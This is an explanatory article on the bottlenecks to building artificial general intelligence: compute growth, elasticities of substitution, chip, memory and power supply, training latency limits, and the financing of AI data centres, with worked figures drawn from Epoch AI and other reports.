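# Bottlenecks on the path to artificial general intelligence and their economic and political effects

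## What a bottleneck is and which inputs AI progress needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. The report uses a lower threshold, counting a system as AGI once it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. A system could meet that threshold and still be a poor cardiologist or chip designer, so a forecast of AGI means little unless the forecaster specifies which definition applies.

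Building AGI takes chips, electricity, money, data, algorithms and research labour. A bottleneck is an input or task so scarce that adding more of the others barely raises output. Economists also call it the binding input, and Jones and Tonetti (2026) prefer "weak link" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* The examples in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) include the O-ring seal of the space shuttle Challenger, since one faulty seal can destroy a shuttle even if every other part works, and the machines that chipmakers buy from the Dutch company ASML.

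### From chips to useful work

The inputs combine in a chain:

money → chips and power → compute → (with data and algorithms) a trained model → (with more compute) useful work → money

Compute is computing power. Engineers measure it in operations (FLOP) for a single training run and in operations per second for a stock of chips. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model fits a large body of data. Research labour improves the algorithms. Researchers try out ideas and keep the few that work, which makes the next training run more productive. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes compute.

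The experiments also need a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs, and the rest on experiments, meaning training that never directly shaped a released product. The size of the largest training run is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a laboratory needs.

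Cunningham and colleagues draw the chain as a graph and measure the strength of each arrow as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the rest stay fixed. The elasticities along a path multiply. If 1 per cent more research effort yields 0.5 per cent better algorithms, and 1 per cent better algorithms yield 0.4 per cent more capability, then 1 per cent more research effort yields 0.2 per cent more capability. If a shortage of data cuts the 0.4 to 0.02, the elasticity of the whole path falls to 0.01, even though research still improves algorithms as much as before. A bottleneck can therefore be measured as an elasticity that has fallen close to zero somewhere on the path.

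### Effective compute

Better algorithms can have the same effect as more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress alone cut the compute needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At least for that task, a laboratory with unchanged hardware could do as much as if it had 700 times as many chips. This gain is called algorithmic efficiency, and it doubles when the same ability needs half the compute. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

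Genewein and colleagues split the growth of effective compute into three annual factors. Better hardware lets a dollar buy about 1.5 times as much compute each year, spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 3. The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10. Hardware improvement and spending alone give 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth they report for the largest training runs.

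Taking one factor out at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Growth that stops | Yearly growth of effective compute | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11.25× | 2.9 |
| hardware | 7.5× | 3.4 |
| spending | 4.5× | 4.6 |
| algorithms | 3.75× | 5.2 |

None of these losses stops progress. Genewein and colleagues consider the case where spending stops growing, and cautiously assume that the compute cost of a given job falls by a factor of 4 each year. A job that costs $1 billion in compute today would then cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A collapse in AI investment would slow progress at the frontier, but today's abilities would still get cheaper.

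The table assumes that each factor keeps growing when another stops. That is doubtful, mainly because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it measured to changes that depend on scale, so flat spending would probably slow algorithmic progress as well. If algorithmic growth fell from 3 to 1.5 times a year when spending went flat, effective compute would grow only 2.25 times a year, and a thousandfold increase would take eight and a half years.

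Of the three numbers, the one for hardware is the firmest, because it rests on about six decades of data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, shows performance per dollar growing by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, almost exactly the DeepMind figure. But the growth was uneven. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips. A measurement over a single year could therefore have shown either stagnation or a boom.

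The growth rate of AI spending depends on whose spending is counted. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5 times a year. According to its *Publications* list for November 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute grows 4 times a year and OpenAI's 3 times. For the whole industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year. That figure looks like the DeepMind number, but it already includes the improvement in the chips. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 suggests that the dollars spent on chips grow about 1.7 times a year, though the two series cover slightly different periods. Spending at the leading laboratories is therefore growing faster than spending across the industry, which can continue only while their share of the world's chips keeps rising.

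So the growth rate of effective compute depends on which compute is measured. With the same factor of 3 for algorithms, the effective compute of the stream of new chips grows 7.5 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows 5 times a year (90 per cent interval 4 to 6), which gives effective compute growth of 15 times a year.

Algorithms are the least certain factor, with published estimates of their yearly improvement ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Even a single estimate can have a wide interval. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists an estimate of 3.22-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.54 to 6.75, based on the falling price of running openly released models at a fixed score on a science test. Using the low end of that interval in the DeepMind product gives a total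 below 6, and using the high end gives a total above 25.

Effective compute is also only an input. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether each tenfold increase adds a fixed amount to ability or multiplies it, so the same trend could lead to very different levels of ability after a decade.

### Complements, substitutes and the ceiling on output

Multiplying the factors also assumes that enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. For example, a laboratory with half the chips would only need algorithms twice as good to compensate. This assumption is roughly right for some pairs of inputs but badly wrong for others. Whether a scarce input is a bottleneck depends on whether more of another input can make up for it.

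Two inputs are substitutes when one can readily replace the other, and complements when each is useful only with the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where a pair lies between these extremes. If research staff become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ per cent. The ratio hardly changes if σ is near zero, as it is for trucks and drivers, but if σ is very large the laboratory drops the more expensive input almost entirely.

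Economists usually write this down as the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

$$Y = \left(aX^{\rho} + (1-a)Z^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here Y is output, X and Z are the inputs, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. When σ is below 1, the exponent ρ is negative. This creates a bottleneck, because increasing one input while the other stays fixed raises output only up to a limit.

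Let X grow without limit while Z stays where it is. A huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so the term with X vanishes. What remains is

$$Y_{\text{new}}^{\rho} = (1-a)Z^{\rho}$$

The weight a is hard to observe, but a firm's accounts can stand in for it. If the firm minimises its costs, the share of its spending that goes to X equals the elasticity of output with respect to X, which in this function is $s = aX^{\rho}/Y^{\rho}$. The part belonging to Z is then $(1-a)Z^{\rho} = (1-s)Y^{\rho}$. Substituting that into the line above and taking the root gives

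$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = (1-s)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Jones and Tonetti derive this ceiling for a whole economy. It implies that if σ is 0.5, infinitely productive software, which makes up about 2 per cent of GDP, would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent.

An AI company is a more direct example. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for serving users. Salaries and everything else made up the other 30 per cent, roughly. If AI made everything in that 30 per cent unlimited while the chips stayed fixed, s would be 0.3. Output would then rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43, if σ = 0.5 (an exponent of −1), and by a factor of 4.2 if σ = 0.8 (an exponent of −4).

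At σ = 1 the function turns into a plain product of powers, $X^{a}Z^{1-a}$, which grows without limit as X does. Above 1 the exponent ρ is positive, the term with X explodes instead of vanishing, and again there is no ceiling. Having no ceiling is not the same as growing fast, however, as smaller increases in X show:

| σ (with s = 0.3) | X rises tenfold | X rises a thousandfold | X becomes unlimited |
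|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.43× |
| 0.8 | 1.8× | 3.1× | 4.2× |
| 1 | 2.0× | 7.9× | no ceiling |
| 1.5 | 2.4× | 51× | no ceiling |

A tenfold increase in one input multiplies output by about 1.4 if the inputs are strong complements and 2.4 if they are clear substitutes, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. With a thousandfold increase, output differs by a factor of about 35 between the two cases. Experience with modest increases therefore reveals little about what abundance would do, which is much of the reason informed people disagree so widely about the future after looking at the same record. Close to σ = 1, the ceiling on output is also extremely sensitive to the exact value of σ. It is about 25 times initial output at σ = 0.9 and nearly 900 times at σ = 0.95.

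Empirical estimates of σ do not settle the question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on AI companies to estimate σ between compute and research labour. The estimate is 2.58 when research compute is measured directly, but −0.10, effectively zero, when compute is measured by the number of frontier-scale experiments it can support. If the higher estimate is right, a fixed stock of chips would not cap the progress gained by adding many more AI researchers, whereas if the lower one is right, adding them would produce no further progress.

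A ceiling holds only while the other input and the list of tasks stay fixed. AI that designs better chips would raise Z as well as X. If AI learns to do part of what the scarce input used to do, the scarce part shrinks and the ceiling rises. A ceiling of 1.43 therefore assumes a particular division of labour, which may not last.

### Hard stops, slower rates and delays

People use "bottleneck" for three situations that affect a forecast very differently. In a hard stop, the scarce input stops growing and nothing can replace it, so output slowly rises to a ceiling and stays there. In a slowdown, the scarce input keeps growing, but more slowly than the other inputs, and if σ is below 1, output eventually grows only as fast as the scarce input. In a delay, supply eventually catches up, and output returns to the path it would have followed.

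If effective compute grows by a factor of 11.25 a year, a thousandfold increase takes 2.9 years and a millionfold increase takes 5.7. If spending goes flat and the growth factor drops to 4.5, the same increases take 4.6 and 9.2 years. A slower rate causes a longer delay the further away the goal is, in this case about 1.7 years for the thousandfold increase and 3.5 for the millionfold. A two-year wait for power stations delays either increase by two years. Under a hard stop, a goal above the ceiling is never reached.

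The clearest candidate for a hard stop in the DeepMind report is the possibility that large neural networks, trained as they are now, cannot reach AGI. In that case more chips would not help, and progress would need a new idea. Genewein and colleagues are less worried about data. They expect that models may generate much of what they need through simulation and practice, so a shortage of data would slow progress rather than stop it. They admit that, for most items on their list, nobody can yet tell which of these effects to expect.

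Delays mostly come from construction. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, represents such frictions as adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to expand capacity quickly than gradually, so firms spread the work out even when they foresee the demand. If demand keeps growing faster than capacity, repeated delays start to look like a slower rate of progress.

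It is hard to tell the three apart while they are happening. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, arrives in volume. A forecaster who mistakes a lull for a trend will predict AGI too late, and the opposite mistake is just as easy.

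The amount of initial spare capacity also matters. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this as the ratio of the compute that infrastructure can support to the compute AGI requires, at the date when software alone would have allowed AGI. With a ratio of 8, hardware and power never limit progress. With a ratio of 2, AGI arrives on time, but capacity later runs short and delays superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than AGI. With a ratio of 0.75, AGI comes late. In the model, effective capacity grows at a continuous rate of 25 per cent a year, so this shortfall takes a little over a year to close. These settings are illustrative, not measured, but they show how the same power grid could have no effect on the date of AGI or determine it.

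### Building AGI and using it

Some bottlenecks keep AGI from being built, while others limit what it does for anyone once it exists. Training compute, data and missing ideas mainly limit building it, and inference compute, regulation and the habits of firms mainly limit using it. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction within AI research. They call work automatable once AI can do it as well as people at equal cost, and note that people may still do that work because of regulation or slow adoption.

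The two kinds of limit can change at different speeds. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw compute capacity grew 2.6 times, so hardware has lately eased the limit on use faster than the growth in raw compute suggests. Adoption looks far slower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

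Slow adoption can still hold up AI development, because development needs money and useful work brings it in. Cunningham and colleagues observe that outside investment, not revenue, pays for most of what the laboratories spend, so this link is weak for now. Investors are in effect covering the gap between what the models can do and what customers have so far found to do with them, and the pace of development depends on how long they are willing to keep investing.

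## Chips, memory and electric power

Investment can add computing power only as fast as factories can make chips and builders can house and power them. The supply chain runs from the machines that print circuits on silicon to the data center's connection to the electricity grid. At several steps, only one to three companies in the world can supply what the next step needs.

### From lithography machine to grid connection

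An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a lithography machine prints circuits with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes machines that use it, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028. Shilov (2026) writes in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that demand should still exceed supply in both years and that customers already want to place orders for 2030.

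Most of the machines that matter for AI go to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designs them. Zhang's *TSMC earnings call* reports that in October 2026 TSMC announced an extra factory for 3-nanometre chips, the generation that Nvidia's Rubin will use. The factory should reach volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. A Korean report on the same call, Park's *TSMC sees no sign at all of slowing chip demand* (2026), says TSMC's capacity has historically grown by only about 5 to 9 per cent a year. Yet the company expects its 2026 sales to grow by 44 per cent in dollars, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). If capacity is still growing at close to its old pace, most of the increase in sales comes from more expensive, more advanced wafers.

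The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. In May 2026, all three were effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines. Epoch expected the shortage to last through 2027. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, thinks supply will probably not catch up before late 2028, according to Herbst's *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (2026). Memory sellers have a reason to overstate scarcity, but if he is right, a shortage that began in early 2025 will have lasted more than three years.

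Packaging joins the memory to the processor on a shared piece of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC also dominates this step, with a process called CoWoS, and has expanded its packaging capacity far faster than it normally expands wafer production. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could package about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly five times as many. Even when the factories exist, a chip takes months to make. TSMC fabricates the processor about 16 weeks before shipment and packages it about 8 weeks before.

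The finished chips need a building and a power supply. A one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build, but expanding the grid to supply it can take much longer. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI put the time for a new American transmission line at about ten years and the average wait to connect a new power plant at five. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, so connecting one can take longer than building it. In 2024, transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site, took up to two years to arrive. The wait is now four or five years, according to *Power Is the First AI Policy*, a report from DRI, a research institute at New York University.

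### The 2024 forecast for 2030

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI used these limits to estimate the largest training run that would be technically feasible by 2030. For each of four possible constraints, its researchers projected the supply in 2030, estimated how much of it one developer could get, and calculated the largest run that amount would allow over two to nine months of training.

Epoch AI estimated how much power a single training run could use in 2030. American data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts (GW), which it expected to grow by about 15 per cent a year to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would need 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company held a third of the AI capacity and used 80 per cent of its share for one run, that run would have about 8 GW. Allowing for errors in each step widened the estimate to a range of 2 to 45 GW.

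| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | fixed by the speed of the hardware | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

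An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022, and a token is a word or piece of a word. Taking the constraints together, Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible. That is about 10,000 times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and training compute would reach that level by 2030 if it kept growing fourfold each year. Epoch expected power to run short first, followed by chips. It left open whether anyone would pay for such a run.

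### The latency limit

Latency is the delay before a result arrives, and it limits training in a way that more chips cannot fix. Training proceeds by repeated correction. The system runs a batch of text through the model, measures the errors, adjusts the model's numbers and only then starts on the next batch. Extra chips can share the work within a batch, but they cannot start a batch before the previous correction is finished. A large model also consists of many layers that must run in order. The shortest possible training time is therefore

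$$T = \frac{D}{B} \times L \times t$$

where D is the number of tokens in the training data, B the number of tokens in a batch, L the number of layers and t the minimum time per layer.

Epoch AI calculated t from measurements of existing chips. One matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a layer, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and sharing the result among eight connected chips takes another 9.2. Each layer needs four multiplications in sequence, and training passes through it twice, once to make a prediction and once to trace the errors back. So t is 8 × 13.7, or about 110 microseconds.

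This delay matters only for enormous models. Assuming a slightly more cautious 120 microseconds per layer and batches of 60 million tokens, the largest model that could be trained in nine months has 700 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it needs 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 233 million batches. To finish in nine months, each batch must take no more than a tenth of a second, which is enough time for about 850 layers. The whole run takes 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

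Bigger batches would help only up to a point. Developers use each batch of text to estimate which way to adjust the model, and once the estimate is good, more text barely improves it. Beyond this point, called the "critical batch size", bigger batches use more compute without greatly reducing the number of adjustments needed.

Halving the delay per layer raises the ceiling by a factor of 2.8. Epoch assumed that the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and the number of layers in proportion to the cube root of the number of parameters. Training time then grows with the parameters to the power of 4/3, while compute grows with their square, so the largest feasible run is proportional to $(TB/t)^{3/2}$. Very large clusters lower the ceiling because signals must travel between servers, which lengthens the delay. Epoch's final range assumes 290 to 440 microseconds per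 layer.

The bottom of that range, 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, is 15 times the run Epoch judged feasible for 2030. With compute growing fourfold a year, developers would reach it about two years later, so latency could start to matter in the early 2030s. Engineers can delay that point by wiring more chips together directly or by finding ways to train with larger batches.

### How the forecast has fared

Training compute has so far kept up with the forecast and may be ahead of it, since Epoch later estimated that compute is growing fivefold a year. The largest run in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At fivefold annual growth, the largest runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP a little over five years later, instead of six.

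The chip forecast also looks accurate. Epoch AI expected the number of AI processors made each year to grow by 30 to 100 per cent and each processor to get 44 per cent faster a year. Together, these rates imply that the total computing power of new chips would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. Since 2024, Epoch AI has measured growth by a factor of 2.5 a year, which is near the middle of that range and means a doubling every nine months. Both more chips and better chips have probably contributed. In an earlier dataset of leading AI supercomputers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year.

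Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. A company with a fifth of the world's supply would have that many once the total reached 100 million. AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That is enough to run about 17 million H100s, since each draws 700 watts and Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other equipment. If most of the chips are newer and more efficient, the total computing power is somewhat higher. If the stock keeps growing at its latest rate of 2.6 times a year, it will pass 100 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2027.

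A leading company's share may be smaller than a fifth. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. A company with a tenth would have to wait until the world's stock reached 200 million, which would take only about nine months longer at the same growth rate. Leading companies' shares are also rising. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock grew threefold in 2025.

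Power supply has grown faster than Epoch AI expected. The 2024 study's central estimate was 30 GW of AI capacity in the United States by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the country. If the United States has a similar share of AI power capacity, its AI data centres already had more than 20 GW at the end of 2025. Part of the increase probably comes from better counting, though, because as late as August 2025 Epoch AI estimated American capacity at about 5 GW.

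That lower figure comes from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI wrote with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). It forecasts that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW, up from just over 100 megawatts (MW) in 2025. The calculation starts from growth in training compute of 4 to 5 times a year. Part of that growth needs no extra power, because leading chips become about 40 per cent more efficient each year and runs get longer by perhaps 10 to 20 per cent a year. With mid-range values, power demand grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year (4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15)). The range describes only demand, because Epoch AI did not model whether utilities could supply that much.

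Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first by power capacity in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment. Colossus 2, run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, is second with 946 MW, though it still ranks first by computing power in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a site of about 2,260 MW would open around October 2027, but the only one planned at that size, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, is due in the second quarter of 2028. Construction of giant sites may therefore be slowing slightly.

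A training run of 4 GW or more would probably have to use several sites at once. The distance between them is probably not a major obstacle. Epoch AI calculated that data centres on an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop across the United States could synchronise in about 110 milliseconds. That would allow 240 million model updates in 300 days, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. In 2025 its researchers outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites, although they expect developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

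### From FLOP to chips, megawatts and dollars

Estimating the physical resources needed for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP requires knowing how much of a chip's advertised speed training really uses. According to Epoch AI, Meta used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. Each chip therefore averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 40 per cent of the H100's peak at the 16-bit precision Meta used.

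Suppose the larger run also reaches 40 per cent of peak, lasts 180 days and uses 8-bit numbers, which doubles the H100's peak to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Each chip then performs 1.24 × 10²² operations, so the run needs 16 million chips. An H100 costs about $30,000 and needs 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment.

The second column assumes chips that do four times as much work per watt and per dollar as H100s, which nobody would use for such a run in 2030. Each chip draws 1,000 watts before cooling. The fourfold gain in efficiency is Epoch's 2024 assumption. Electricity costs 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price American data centres paid at the time.

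| | H100s | Chips four times better |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 16 million | 2.8 million |
| Power capacity | 27 GW | 6.8 GW |
| Price of the chips | $480 billion | $120 billion |
| Electricity for the run | $10 billion | $2.6 billion |

A run half as long would need twice as many chips and twice the power capacity, but the same total amount of electricity. The 6.8 GW is within the range that Epoch and EPRI forecast. It is three times the planned capacity of the largest site now under construction.

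The last two rows explain much of how AI companies behave towards the power industry. Electricity for the run costs about 2 per cent of the price of the chips. This slightly understates electricity's relative cost, because the chips can do other work afterwards. Leading chips stay in use for frontier training for about 3.9 years after release, according to Epoch AI. If the run is charged only for the 180 days it uses the chips, their cost falls to $15 billion, and electricity costs about a sixth as much. Even so, doubling the price of power would hardly change a company's plans.

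If their cost is spread over 3.9 years, $120 billion of chips lose about $31 billion of value a year, whether or not they are running. A 6.8 GW gas power station without carbon capture would cost about $6 billion at the price Epoch AI used in 2024. An AI company would rather build its own power station than leave the chips idle for three months, because the idle chips would lose more value than the station costs.

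### Is American power scarce or only dearer?

Analysts disagree sharply about how much electricity supply limits AI. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. Researchers at Epoch AI took the opposite view in a December 2025 essay, which Epoch summarises as explaining "why power is less of a bottleneck than you think".

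The case for real scarcity rests on delays that more spending has not removed. Nearly half of the 12 GW of American data centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation by the spring, according to NYU DRI, which blames a shortage of electrical equipment. AEP Ohio, a utility, had stopped connecting new data centres. Building a private gas plant does not always solve the problem. Mother Jones (2025) reported that GE Vernova, the leading American maker of gas turbines, had orders for roughly the next decade.

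The country does, however, have plenty of generating capacity that stands idle for much of the year. Its coal plants and more efficient gas plants ran at 50 to 55 per cent of capacity over the past decade, according to S&P Global. But supply has to match demand at every moment, and the spare capacity disappears on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings. A data centre that could switch off at those times would need far less new generation. A Duke University study found that the existing grid could take on nearly 100 GW of new demand if the new users cut their consumption by 0.5 per cent over the year, Mother Jones reports. For a data centre, that equals about 44 hours of complete shutdown.

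New generating capacity can also grow quickly where developers can connect it to the grid. On the main Texas grid, peak solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to Works in Progress. Building the power supply still costs much less than the chips. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that new gas plants and their fuel would add about 20 per cent to the cost of an H100 cluster. It expected this to rise to 40 per cent by 2030, assuming that each dollar of chips would need twice as much power. Epoch AI has since found that power per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat, so the 20 per cent estimate may be closer to the actual cost.

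The two sides are mostly describing different things. The United States has enough energy over a year but too few connections that can deliver a gigawatt to a chosen place by a chosen date. Companies get round this by paying more, moving to another region or generating their own power, and the largest sites have kept growing. For AI as a whole, the power constraint currently seems to raise costs and cause delays, though it can stop a particular project in Ohio entirely. Local opposition can also block a project, regardless of grid capacity.

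### The tightest input in late 2026

Memory was probably the scarcest physical input in late 2026, with 3-nanometre processors close behind. The best evidence is that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor output, according to Epoch AI. When processors are scarce, Nvidia can outbid the makers of phones and laptops for TSMC's wafers. But it has almost no other buyers to outbid for HBM, so making more AI chips requires new memory factories.

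The four companies' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of that increase to HBM.

Statements by TSMC offer indirect evidence that power was less of a bottleneck than chips. In October 2026 the company said that demand exceeded supply even after it had checked its customers' finances, data centre construction and access to electricity. Park reports that TSMC had sent a team to the United States to look at the sites. The company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027. It had a motive to reassure investors, because Asian chip shares were falling sharply. But it was also spending $60 billion to $64 billion that year based on this judgement, and would lose heavily if its chips sat in warehouses for lack of power.

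In late 2024 packaging was the tightest constraint on AI chip production, but TSMC then eased the shortage by expanding capacity. The packaging shortfall should fall from 20 per cent to about 10 per cent by the end of 2026, according to a TrendForce estimate that Cortex Advisory cites. Memory became the tightest constraint in 2025, partly because newer chips use more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, more than double the 141 in the older H200.

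Processors are the most likely next bottleneck. In a 2024 study, Epoch did not expect wafers to limit AI before 2030, but Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) described a shortage of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in March 2026. If AI companies need 60 per cent more processors each year and total output grows by 20 per cent, their share of output will rise from 12 per cent in 2025 to about half in 2030. As phone makers' share shrinks, AI companies will find it harder to get more processors by outbidding them.

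People's answers also depend on their place in the supply chain. A developer with chips on order and no grid connection will name power, while a chip designer with finished processors and no HBM will name memory. Both can be right about their own projects. These delays often overlap. If a site waits two years for its grid connection and 18 months of that time for its chips, it opens after two years, so a forecaster who adds the delays will predict AGI too late.

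Ending one shortage also raises production less than the shortage's severity suggests, because production can rise only until another component runs out. The computing power of new chips kept growing at much the same rate while the tightest input shifted from packaging to memory. That overall rate has been a better guide for forecasting than any single shortage, though it could still change if demand weakens. Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that today's memory shortage could give way to overcapacity, a risk for any manufacturer deciding now how much to build for 2028.

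## Financing and public consent for data centres

AI companies can run out of money, or of places that will let them build, while chips and power are still for sale. They pay for computing power from revenue, by selling shares or by borrowing. Revenue alone rarely covers rapid growth, even in a healthy business. Suppose a company's equipment lasts four years, its purchases grow 2.5 times a year, and it earns just enough to cover the wear on everything it owns. The wear in any year is a quarter of the last four years' purchases. As a fraction of the current year's purchases, that is

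$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2.5} + \tfrac{1}{2.5^2} + \tfrac{1}{2.5^3}\right) \approx 0.41$$

Investors or lenders have to supply the other 59 per cent. If they stop, growth slows even though no supplier has run short.

Investors may well want to pause between increases in spending on compute. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that they would rather fund compute in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns before paying for the next step. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. If growth is 2.5 times a year, a tenfold step takes two and a half years. If investors then wait a year to see the returns, average growth falls to 1.9 times a year.

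### Spending as a share of the economy

Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware spending grows about 2.5-fold a year, a rate that an industry this large cannot sustain for long. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and should spend about twice that, or roughly $760 billion, in 2026. *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* (Klein, 2025) puts the American economy at $30 trillion. If the economy grows 5 per cent a year in current dollars, the firms' 2026 investment will equal about 2.4 per cent of GDP.

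This base is broad because it includes spending abroad and on things other than AI. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, Juniewicz (2026) counts only American spending on data centre construction, computing hardware and networking equipment for AI, which came to about 0.8 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026.

| 2026 base | Yearly growth | Passes 5% of GDP | Passes 10% of GDP |
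|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms' capital spending (2.4%) | 2.5× | 2027 | 2028 |
| Five firms' capital spending (2.4%) | 1.7× | 2028 | 2029 |
| American AI infrastructure (0.8%) | 2.5× | 2029 | 2029 |
| American AI infrastructure (0.8%) | 1.7× | 2030 | 2032 |

Chip sales imply the slower rate for the whole industry. At 2.5 times a year, the broad measure rises from 2.4 per cent of GDP to 5.7 per cent in 2027 and 13.7 per cent in 2028. Starting from a base one-third the size would delay reaching these levels by little more than a year.

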